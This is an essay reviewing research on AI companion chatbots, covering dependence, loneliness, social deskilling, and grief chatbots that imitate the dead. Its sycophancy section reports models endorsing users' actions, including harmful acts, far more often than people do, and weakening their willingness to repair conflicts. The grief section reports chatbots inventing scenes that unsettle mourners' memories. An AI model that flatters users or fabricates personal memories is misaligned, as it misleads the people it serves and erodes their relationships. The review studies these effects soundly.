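The strongest evidence for comparing companions with addictive products comes from the individual results in Kirk and colleagues' trial. They sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their distress at separation rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without becoming more distressed at separation. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming.

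Warm models made this last pattern somewhat more common. About one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotions with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one, at one more for every 11. If the effect is real, it would involve a great many users of popular chatbots.

The main classification behind the 23% figure counted only the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point would be in this group. Since separation distress rose in general, many people could be in the group without any remarkable change, so 23% is not the share of people who became addicted.

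Replika turned out to be less habit-forming than word games in a trial by Guingrich and Graziano, who had predicted it would be no more so. Four weeks after the trial ended, they asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 who replied in each group, 40 had kept playing the games and 14 had kept using Replika. By the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing and six were still using Replika.

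In Li's trial, students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had written one sentence a day in a journal. A chatbot seems to be more habit-forming than such a journal, but less habit-forming than a good puzzle or texting another student. Most people who did not seek out a chatbot find it fairly easy to give up.

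This does not settle whether chatbots are addictive for some people. Someone who plays Wordle every morning for years because she enjoys it, and is only mildly annoyed if she misses a day, has a habit rather than an addiction. Most people who buy a lottery ticket don't develop a gambling problem, and we would learn little about those who do from an average over ordinary buyers. Guingrich and Graziano's participants had joined a study that assigned them Replika and paid them to use it. People who download a companion app because they are desperate for company may respond very differently.

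Other trials suggest that attachment is more common than dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot socially and 60 used technology as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot than the comparison group did, but not more dependent on it. In Fang and colleagues' trial, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, on a scale that starts at 1.

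Kirk and colleagues do not call the pattern an addiction. With drugs and gambling, larger doses usually deepen dependence, but their participants became less attached to the warmest model than to a moderately warm one. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, whereas they found mainly a lack of benefit. They think displacement fits better, meaning that heavy use takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends. On present evidence, that seems the better description for most users, but a minority may meet a stricter definition of dependence, and a trial of the general population would include too few of them to study.

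### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

An average effect near zero could mean that some people benefit while others suffer. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Loneliness depended more on personality, social network size and whether use had become problematic. The researchers sorted users into seven profiles. Some users had become more confident with other people, while others were at risk of becoming more isolated.

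People with few friends may be at particular risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a study of companion users. The researchers fear a vicious circle in which people with small social networks use companions intensely, see even less of others and become lonelier. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports on a study of Character.AI users. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, though 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Those who named companionship as their main reason tended to report lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.47, where −1 would be the strongest possible. But unhappy people have more reason to look for a companion, so one would expect a correlation like this even if the app had no effect on them.

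The trial by Guingrich and Graziano gives some reason to doubt that vulnerable people are always affected more. They identified 31 people in the Replika group with more mental health conditions, greater loneliness, lower self-esteem and similar signs of vulnerability. These people did not report a greater effect on their relationships than the other 47 did. The groups were so small, though, that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

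Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, attributing more of a mind to it, reported larger and mostly positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. Those who had wanted company at the start tended to see it this way. However, Guingrich and Graziano did not randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who like a chatbot may be more likely both to attribute a mind to it and to say it has improved their lives. How humanlike participants found Replika was not linked to their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives.

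Trusting a chatbot may itself be a risk. In exploratory analyses from the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, and that people who generally attach strongly to others tended to be lonelier at the end of the study.

Some people report large benefits. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. These are users' own accounts, and nobody can know what would have happened without it, but they are a reason not to judge companions only by their average effect on loneliness.

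Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both Li's trial and the year-long survey, thinks that companions could still help people who are more isolated than students, such as some older adults. A companion may displace very little human contact for someone without company, as with Paro in care homes. These are also the people whom trials of students and online volunteers are least likely to include.

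## Effects on a person's own coping skills and human relationships

Deskilling means that a person gets worse at coping or relating to others because they have relied on a chatbot instead. It could happen to Joan even if, after a year with the chatbot, she is no lonelier and could give it up without much distress. She used to be able to calm down on the bus home, and she knew how to ring a friend and apologise after a quarrel. She might now do either less well because she has been turning to the chatbot. The term also covers a teenager who never learns to do these things.

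### The deskilling argument

Critics put the argument in different ways, but it usually has four steps:

1. Regulating emotions and repairing conflicts are skills.
2. People need practice to acquire these skills and to keep them.
3. A companion that is always available and usually agreeable takes away much of the practice.
4. So people who rely on one become worse at coping alone and at getting on with others.

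There is reasonable evidence that responding with empathy is a skill, in the sense that people can get better at it through training. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, describes one by Koegel and colleagues in which training improved the empathetic responses of autistic adolescents and adults.

People probably need practice to learn these skills, but it is less clear how quickly an adult would lose them without it. Research on companions has not established whether the ability to mend a friendship fades within years, like a language learned at school, or usually lasts, like the ability to ride a bicycle learned in childhood.

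The third step depends on what Joan would otherwise have done. If she used to ring her friend, she has lost practice at explaining herself, putting up with a blunt reply and asking how the friend was. If she used to pour a glass of wine and turn on the television, she has lost no practice and may have gained some, because the chatbot prompts her to name what she feels. There is good evidence that chatbots tend to be agreeable, and some evidence that they change whom people want to talk to. But no published study seems to have tested the conclusion directly by measuring how well people cope unaided before and after months with a companion.

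Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, separate three harms that the argument tends to combine: social deskilling, moral deskilling and social demotivation. (They also call these companions hostile, because of who profits from them.) With social deskilling, Joan might get worse at reading her friend's tone or waiting her turn to talk. With moral deskilling, she might get worse at noticing that she has wronged someone. If she could still do all of this but no longer felt like ringing anyone, she would be demotivated rather than deskilled. Lost motivation could lead to lost skill, since people who stop seeing others also stop practising. But showing a loss of skill requires different evidence from showing a loss of motivation, and most experiments so far have measured what people want or intend to do, not what they can do.

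### Flattery and the repair of a quarrel

The best-known experiments on how chatbots affect conflicts are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and more than 6,000 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the user's action, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

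On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. These models are now old, but Chi and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 suggest that newer ones still often endorse a user's account.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or to disapprove.

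| Change with affirming replies, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, take the initiative or change one's own behaviour. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor participants' belief about whether a human had written it made a significant difference to these judgements. One possible reason for the effect is that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

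The experiments compared a reply that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so they cannot separate the effect of the flattery from that of the criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but people often read it as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with an impartial one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but they suggest that criticism caused part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A friend who tells Joan that she owes her manager an apology may do more for the relationship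 than a chatbot that avoids taking sides.

The experiments support the third step of the argument. If a chatbot regularly talks Joan out of awkward conversations, she will have fewer to learn from. The experiments do not show that anyone lost a skill. Someone who does not want to apologise after one conversation may still know how to do it. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been in the right, in which case an apology would not have been a better outcome.

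#### Why people prefer the flattering version

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The researchers think affirmation is rewarding because it lets people keep seeing themselves as decent without having to change. Many participants also described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion.

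Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, who tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective, so some people evidently can tell the difference and want the criticism.

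One of the young adults Liu and Ishfaq interviewed once asked a chatbot about an argument, accepted its judgement that he was in the wrong, and apologised. On other occasions the chatbot agreed with him, and he went into the confrontation more confident, telling the other person that they could ask it too.

### Whether people stop seeking each other out

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 American adults either discussed personal topics every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It also narrowed the gap between how inclined they were to ask close friends or family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI, by about a third of a point. But they spent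 just as much time with other people, and they did not become less willing to accept that they might be mistaken. A decline in that willingness might be an early sign that flattery causes moral deskilling.

A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests how satisfaction could fall. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small. If Joan's friend rings an hour after the chat and asks how work is going, Joan might say "fine" because she doesn't want to tell the whole story again. Her friend then misses a chance to help, and perhaps to mention that she has had a bad week too.

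*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a change in preference, from Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. As in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, though, a few weeks of conversations changed people's stated preferences but had no detectable effect on how much time they spent with others. It is unknown whether their behaviour would change after a year.

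#### The research in *Psychology & Marketing*

Stronger claims have circulated about research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*. The first of two PsyPost summaries, Petrova (2026), is titled *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. It describes two experiments with students. In the first, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with empathy and emotional language, and the others read about one that gave generic replies. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In the second experiment, with 350 students, both effects were larger when students imagined using a phone app that showed the chatbot sitting next to them, superimposed on the camera's view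 of the room.

The comparison between scenarios supports only the narrow causal claim that reading about a more empathetic chatbot changed what students predicted. Nobody in either experiment used the chatbot long enough for their friendships to weaken, and the researchers measured expected wellbeing, not mental health or friendships. People are also bad at predicting such effects. De Freitas's participants, for example, underestimated how much a chatbot would relieve their loneliness.

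Gupta and colleagues had started from real users' comments, and these fit the students' predictions. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) quotes one user whose stress had "gone down to almost zero" and another who hardly had time left to see friends. The comments show that some users experience this trade-off, but not how many do or whether the friendships were already fading.

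#### An objection that does not depend on lost skills

Even if a companion leaves a person's skills and social life intact, one philosopher would still see a loss in some uses of it. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that the capacity for friendship is among the most valuable people have, and that obstructing its exercise is bad in itself. On this view, someone who tries to befriend a chatbot is obstructed every time because she cannot succeed, much like a pedestrian whose way a stranger keeps blocking. Helton accepts that relief from loneliness could outweigh this harm.

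The argument is weakest for users who know what they are doing. A reader of Helton's essay replied that there is nothing wrong with deliberately tying your own legs together, even though it makes walking impossible. If a lonely man knows that the chatbot cannot be his friend but treats it as one to cheer himself up, it is not clear that anything has thwarted him. Helton's objection also does not apply to Joan if she only wants to calm down, or to a shy person who uses a chatbot to practise talking to people.

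### Practising with a machine and coping without it

Companions might improve people's skills mainly by letting them practice. An anxious person may avoid difficult conversations altogether, so rehearsing with a chatbot would add practice rather than replace practice with people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports interviews with 15 users of companion chatbots, who described rehearsing social situations and getting validation, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. Huang and colleagues similarly found that people writing on Reddit valued being able to experiment with social interaction without being judged.

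Such practice is useful only if people can apply what they learned with the machine in a different setting. *Social robots in adult psychiatry* describes a trial by Kumazaki and colleagues that tested this. Fifteen autistic young adults who were looking for work had a mock job interview with a human on the first day and again on the fifth. In between, seven of them practised with a humanlike robot that a person controlled remotely, and the other eight studied common interview questions. Using a human interviewer for everyone was the right way to test transfer, but groups this small can provide only tentative evidence.

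Practising with a machine can also make a person's skills worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), 94 novice counsellors practised on patients played by a language model. Those who practised without feedback learned to make fewer inappropriate suggestions, because the simulated patients responded sceptically to such suggestions. But their empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. The researchers explain that the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not the counsellor showed empathy, so the counsellors could not learn empathy from those reactions. They conclude that simulated practice needs structured feedback.

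Joan would face the same problem if she used a chatbot to rehearse her talk with her manager. A chatbot that accepts any apology, however grudging, cannot show her which apologies a person would accept. Koegel and colleagues' empathy training worked, but it was designed to teach, while companion apps are usually designed to be pleasant company.

#### Reappraisal without the chatbot

People might also learn a way of thinking from a chatbot and later use it on their own. If the chatbot often asks Joan whether her manager was criticising one report or all of her work, she may begin to ask this herself. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) describes a robot that repeatedly guided people at a university through reappraisal. Participants reported understanding and controlling their emotions better, and their usual ways of regulating emotions became more constructive. This is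 encouraging, but people who feel more in control may not cope better with a new upset when no robot is there.

In *Moodie*, Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026) asked 21 people prone to feeling left out on social media to talk to a chatbot for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. Some used a purpose-built chatbot called Moodie and others used ordinary GPT-4o. Both groups reported less self-blame and rumination afterwards. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers did not test how people coped after they stopped using the chatbot.

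Two of the Moodie users described different results from such a week. One said that the chatbot had suggested keeping a journal, which she had not really considered before. Another said that when the feeling came back, she could go to Moodie "instead of feeling lost". Both might report less rumination on a questionnaire, but only the first had clearly gained something she could use without Moodie.

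One sign of learning would be that people need the chatbot less over time. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report on two weeks of use of their companion program. Participants' descriptions of events got about 3% shorter each day, yet they rated the help more highly and used the program as often at the end as at the beginning. One participant had learned to name their emotion outright, while another wrote less because the advice had become repetitive. Steady use is weak evidence against learning, though, because the study scheduled daily check-ins and paid people according to how much they completed.

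#### Keeping the chatbot within limits

Several of Liu and Ishfaq's participants already tried to keep using their own skills. One had learned a structure for disagreeing with her family "by heart" from a chatbot's drafts, and no longer copied the wording. Another took phrases he liked but insisted on writing the message himself. He wanted the AI to withdraw gradually, like training wheels coming off a bicycle. A third thought the AI should stop responding when the same question kept coming up.

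These participants had chosen to discuss responsible use with researchers, so they may be more careful than most users. Using a chatbot well also required some of the skills it was supposed to teach. One woman told it in advance which suggestions would upset her, and another had to argue with it when its replies pushed her towards extreme conclusions. Someone who cannot yet recognise what upsets them, or tell when a reply is making things worse, would find it much harder to guide a chatbot in these ways.

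### Children and adolescents

Children and teenagers are still learning to manage their emotions and repair quarrels. A 13-year-old who relies on a chatbot may have had only a few serious arguments with friends, while a 40-year-old who does so has had decades of arguments. The main risk for the teenager would be failing to develop these skills.

Some trials have found benefits for children. In one by Miao and colleagues, which *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* also reviews, children with ADHD read stories interactively with a chatbot. They had fewer impulsive outbursts and cooperated more with their parents, and the chatbot did as well as professional social workers. The improvement with parents is some of the better evidence that gains made with a chatbot transfer to human relationships. But the trial tested a structured teaching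 activity for children with ADHD, so it is weak evidence of how spending every evening with a romantic character affects a teenager.

Most of the evidence on teenagers' everyday use of chatbots describes how they use them. An opinion piece in the Oman Observer describes teenagers who asked AI for quick "vibe checks" on how to treat other people. They did not want to take these questions to parents or friends, and did not see the AI as a replacement for anyone. The writer worries that constant praise will make them less able to deal with messy relationships. That may happen, but a shy boy who checks whether a message sounds rude may also send more messages. Scientific American likewise suggests that chatbots may give isolated teenagers practice in conversation.

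Much of the case for serious developmental harm is extrapolation. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* cites a 2023 survey in which 45% of American high school students did not feel close to people at school, and Irish figures showing that the share of 13-year-olds with three or fewer close friends rose from 41% to 53% in a decade. These findings about loneliness help explain why a teenager might want a companion, but they don't show how having one affects her. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang and colleagues' trial excluded people under 18. The same article quotes the children's media group Common Sense Media, which concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. That advice is defensible as a precaution while the evidence is missing, but it is not itself evidence of deskilling.

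### How researchers could detect deskilling

*Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Pacheco-Cavero and colleagues, 2026) presents a new questionnaire that measures how much people feel AI helps them regulate their emotions. The researchers wrote eight statements, had five psychologists review them, and dropped two that overlapped with the others. People rate the remaining six from 1 to 5, and these cover whether AI helps them identify, organise, understand, reinterpret or moderate everyday emotions.

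The researchers tested the scale on 538 Peruvian adults, mostly university-educated and in their twenties. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, which supports adding the answers into a single score. However, a single score fit the answers poorly on one standard check, partly because some statements were still too similar.

A high score means that a person finds AI helpful, and the researchers state that it does not measure benefit or dependence. They left out statements about compulsive use and replacing other people because existing questionnaires cover those. The scale alone therefore cannot detect deskilling. Joan might score 28 out of 30 because the chatbot has taught her to reinterpret a rebuke, while a colleague might get the same score because he can no longer reinterpret one without it.

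To tell them apart, researchers would have to take the chatbot away. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) shows how this works in arithmetic. Participants practised ten fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant, and saw the correct solution after each one. Everyone then did six problems without help and rated their confidence in each answer. The group that practised alone shows how much people would have learned without AI, and the confidence ratings can reveal people who overestimate how much they learned.

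An equivalent study of emotions would be harder to run because there is more than one good way to handle a rebuke, unlike a fraction problem with a correct answer. Researchers could play participants an upsetting message and ask them to calm down, or have them work through a staged disagreement with a stranger. Raters who don't know which group each participant is in would score how well they do. Researchers would also need to test everyone at the start to see whether people lost an ability they already had. The arithmetic experiment can show only that people learned less with AI.

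The study would also have to last for months, since adults probably do not lose a skill like apologising in three weeks. Researchers would randomly assign some people to an agreeable companion, some to a chatbot that encourages them to work things out themselves, and some to no chatbot. They would record how often each person talked to friends, to see whether the companion had replaced practice with other people. After withdrawing the companion, they would need to wait a while before testing, because someone who misses her companion might do badly out of distress.

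Finally, the study would need to separate ability from motivation, as Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne do. Researchers could ask participants to repair the staged disagreement as well as they can, and ask their friends whether the participants still make up with them after real disagreements. A participant who does well in the staged disagreement but has stopped calling her friends after a quarrel has lost motivation rather than ability.

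## Grief, lost companions and chatbots that imitate the dead

Suppose Joan's father dies the following winter. He was the person she texted about work, and she still has eight years of his messages. She could reread them or use them to build a chatbot that answers in his style. Either would be an affective artifact, but the chatbot would imitate her father rather than only remind her of him.

People can also grieve for the companion itself. Companies have changed or withdrawn several since 2023, and some users reacted as though someone had died.

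### Making a chatbot of a dead person

When Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot so she could keep talking to him. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, report that the chatbot's neural network learned from more than 30 million lines of Russian text and thousands of messages the two had exchanged. The chatbot could therefore produce fluent Russian with Mazurenko's turns of phrase. Replika began as its successor.

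People no longer need to train a model to make a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to such a chatbot for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant that can play a dead person from a written description, as it can any other persona. One woman entered a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another participant supplied his friend's favourite expressions, and some used old recordings to imitate the dead person's voice.

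They kept adjusting the chatbot afterwards. One woman objected, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man excused his chatbot's memory lapses, saying his uncle had been old and would naturally forget things.

A chatbot's imitation of a dead person depends heavily on what the mourner provides. One granddaughter left out anything that might shame the family. If a daughter leaves out her father's temper, the model has no information about it. If she asks about a holiday she never described, the model may generate a plausible memory of it.

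### Letting go or staying connected

Whether such a chatbot would help Joan depends partly on what it means to grieve well. On an older view, often attributed to Freud, a mourner has to accept that the relationship is over and detach from it emotionally, which frees her to form new attachments to the living.

In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out an alternative, the continuing bonds approach. On this view, a relationship changes when someone dies but does not have to end, and the mourner continues throughout her life to work out what the loss means. Joan might cook her father's recipes or ask herself what he would have said about her manager.

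Both approaches expect the mourner to accept the death. They differ over whether a strong tie to the dead person years later is a sign that something has gone wrong. If Joan still talks to the chatbot after five years, someone who holds the older view would worry for that reason alone. A defender of continuing bonds would first want to know how the conversations affect her.

Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots can restore some "habits of intimacy", the shared routines through which people feel close and make sense of the world together. Their examples are conversation, emotion regulation and shared time. When Joan texted her father after work, he helped her decide how seriously to take the day's events. When he died, she lost the person who would have helped her cope with such a loss.

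A chatbot that answers in a familiar tone might partly fill this gap. One of Mazurenko's friends regularly vented about work to his chatbot. Another used its "advice" option and felt he was getting to know Mazurenko better. Krueger and Osler suggest that knowing the chatbot is there could also make someone more resilient, since some mourners take comfort from knowing they can return to a dead person's Facebook page.

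Krueger and Osler's point about shared time draws on the poet Denise Riley, who felt that time had stopped when her son died, although she knew it continued for everyone else. Staying in that stopped time was painful, but it was also a way to stay close to him. A conversation with a chatbot might give a mourner a short period of such time within an ordinary day. Krueger and Osler do not claim this would suit everyone.

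Fabry and Alfano (2024), in *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age*, describe chatbots that imitate the dead as affective scaffolds that shape a mourner's emotions, as earlier technologies of mourning did. They think these chatbots may transform people's bonds with the dead, and they see both benefits and dangers. Joan would have tailored the chatbot closely to her own needs and might trust it more than anything else to calm her, which could make it both unusually comforting and hard to give up.

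*The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (Lindemann, 2022) focuses on the dangers of chatbots that imitate the dead. Mourners can feel torn between acknowledging a loss and denying it, and Lindemann argues that a technology shaping their emotions at such a time can harm their wellbeing.

### Whether the chatbot replaces the dead

The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry that people will use chatbots that imitate the dead to replace them instead of remembering them. A photograph keeps a daughter aware that her father is gone, but a chatbot that texts her as him every evening might help her avoid noticing his absence.

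Stokes thinks this would wrong her father in two ways. It would use him as a means of making her feel better, and it would treat him as replaceable, as if she would have loved anyone who filled his role. He compares it to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. Krueger and Osler add another concern, drawing on Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi. Grief hurts, but people may learn through it who they are without the person they have lost, and a replacement could deprive them of that.

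Krueger and Osler agree that replacement would be bad but doubt that most people will attempt it. The chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity", because Joan can tell it about her day but it has no experiences of its own to share. They also apply fictionalism, which treats her chats as a game of make-believe, like the imaginary conversations people have always held with the dead. Because the chatbot is an imperfect copy, it should help her adjust to her father's absence without hiding it.

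This reply depends on mourners still feeling the difference. A model can now generate a convincing account of what a mourner's dead father did that morning, and an app can send it to her before she writes anything. Nobody would have lived the morning it describes, but she would find the asymmetry harder to notice in the conversation.

The reply also does not cover another kind of replacement. For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots. One widower had a Replika as a romantic partner and described it as "always more like a replacement" for his wife. It did not simulate her, so it could not remind him of what he had lost by imitating her imperfectly. Stokes's charge that he was treating her as replaceable still seems too harsh, since widowers also remarry.

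### The argument from predictive processing

In *A pessimistic approach to griefbots*, Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau (2025) accept that these chatbots are affective scaffolds but recommend against using them. They restate the older view of grief in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and revises its model of the world when those predictions fail.

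A good model makes events unsurprising. If *m* is a person's model and *o* is what she observes, the model evidence is p(*o* | *m*), the probability of those observations given the model. According to the free-energy principle, the brain improves its model by reducing a quantity called free energy, *F*, which is always at least as large as the surprise:

*F* ≥ −log p(*o* | *m*)

Reducing *F* therefore lowers the ceiling on surprise and favours models with more evidence.

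While Joan's father is alive, her model predicts that he will reply when she texts him about a bad day. After his death he no longer replies, and repeated disappointments push her to revise the model until it no longer includes a father who answers. A chatbot that replies in his style confirms part of the old prediction. Araya and Arriagada-Bruneau argue that it obstructs and prolongs the revision, and leaves her with a more rigid model that adapts badly to change. They conclude that there is something inherently wrong with the idea of such a chatbot.

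But Joan's model could instead become one in which her father is dead and a program is imitating him. She set up the chatbot, so its replies are what she should expect under that model. The model therefore also has high evidence, and she can hold it without giving up the chatbot. The preference for detachment comes from the older view of grief, not from the mathematics alone.

Krueger and Osler's argument is more convincing about habits than about beliefs. They describe how mourners may reach across the bed for someone they know is dead, or look for that person when coming home. Such expectations presumably fade because they are never met. If Joan reaches for her phone after every bad day and always gets a reply, her habit may never fade.

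That could be harmless if she also starts telling her friends about her bad days, but more serious if she never does. A saved voicemail might slow the same adjustment somewhat, and few people would condemn keeping one, so this effect would not show that the chatbot is inherently wrong.

### What mourners report

Most of Li and Lan's participants described relief. Some had friends who told them to move on, or they feared exhausting people with their sadness, whereas the chatbot was always available. One woman compared her chatbot to a crutch that supported her for a moment.

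Several mourners wanted to resolve something left unfinished. One of Li and Lan's participants felt guilty because she had thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the chatbot, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, but she felt better. Saying aloud what she had never been able to confess might have helped her no matter who was listening, but only her grandmother could have forgiven her.

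The mourners in Xygkou and colleagues' study used simulations of the dead for different purposes. A man who had never been close to his father tried out a conversation they might have had, and found it "strangely therapeutic". A software engineer let his daughter talk to a simulation of the grandfather she had never met, then answered the questions that the simulation couldn't answer. Another man used a chatbot of his late fiancée to refresh his memories of her, and said he was connecting with those memories rather than with the chatbot.

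When a chatbot imitates a dead person, getting facts wrong may matter less than getting the way the person spoke wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. Ghost of a Deceased Loved One* describes research at the University of Colorado Boulder in which participants were largely positive about these chatbots. Invented facts did not seem to spoil the experience, but people disliked endearments the dead person would never have used, such as "champ".

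Some details that a chatbot invents can affect a user's memory. One of Li and Lan's participants showed her chatbot an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and that she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. She wondered, "did something like this really happen?" and could not tell whether she had forgotten the scene or the chatbot had made it up. Some Character.AI users in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* feared that a chatbot might overwrite their real memories, and warned others about it.

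Such inventions may comfort mourners, but many also want to remember the person accurately. A photograph can mislead Joan about whether her father was happy that day, but unlike a chatbot, it can't add new scenes to his life each time she looks at it. Li and Lan also found that users tended to idealise the dead. One woman was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been because she did not want the chatbot to be like that.

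These accounts show what some users value and fear, but not how often such chatbots help. Li and Lan interviewed only people who had used one for at least a month, so they left out anyone who tried one once and hated it. Nine of Xygkou and colleagues' ten participants were men, and only some of the ten had simulated the dead person. Neither study followed comparable mourners who did not use a chatbot, and Li and Lan say the long-term effects remain unclear.

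### Chatbots of former partners

The philosopher Pilar Lopez-Cantero has extended the debate to break-up chatbots, which imitate a former partner. *Non-death loss and GenAI* also considers chatbots of living people.

Which theory of grief fits better depends partly on whether the lost person has died or has ended the relationship. A defender of continuing bonds can say that Joan's father remains part of her life, and that no other relationship with him is now possible. But a former partner has a life elsewhere and may have ended the relationship precisely to stop having such conversations. Letting go then also respects his decision, so the older view seems more suitable.

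A chatbot that imitates a former partner could also sustain a hope of reconciliation, which is impossible after a death. If it generates an apology, its user may start to think that her former partner is sorry and write to him. Unlike a dead person, he can contradict the imitation, but it can also hurt him. He might reasonably object to her using his private messages this way, even if she never tells anyone.

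After a break-up, there are better uses for a chatbot than imitating the former partner. The chatbot in the break-up experiment helped people without doing so. Someone might still gain from rehearsing with an imitation what she never got to say, as some mourners did, but she could do that in one conversation and then delete the chatbot. Lopez-Cantero has also written with Alfred Archer about the value of heartbreak. If heartbreak can itself be worthwhile, a chatbot that makes it seem as if the partner never left could deprive someone of that value as well as a chance to recover.

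### When the companion itself disappears

#### Replika

In February 2023 Replika's maker stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Companions that had flirted with their users for months began to turn them down. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. Ciriello and colleagues, whose case study Lai summarises, found that users treated the change as the death of their companion and felt bereaved and betrayed.

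De Freitas and colleagues studied the same update. They found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In further experiments, Replika users said they would mourn losing their companion more than losing various other products.

#### Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down at the end of September 2023. Jaime Banks found that its users described the ending as deletion, departure or death. Lai explains that how they coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Those who thought of it as portable, such as an idea or a set of data, could try to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought it existed only in that app were more likely to grieve an irreversible death.

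#### GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within days it brought GPT-4o back as an option. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

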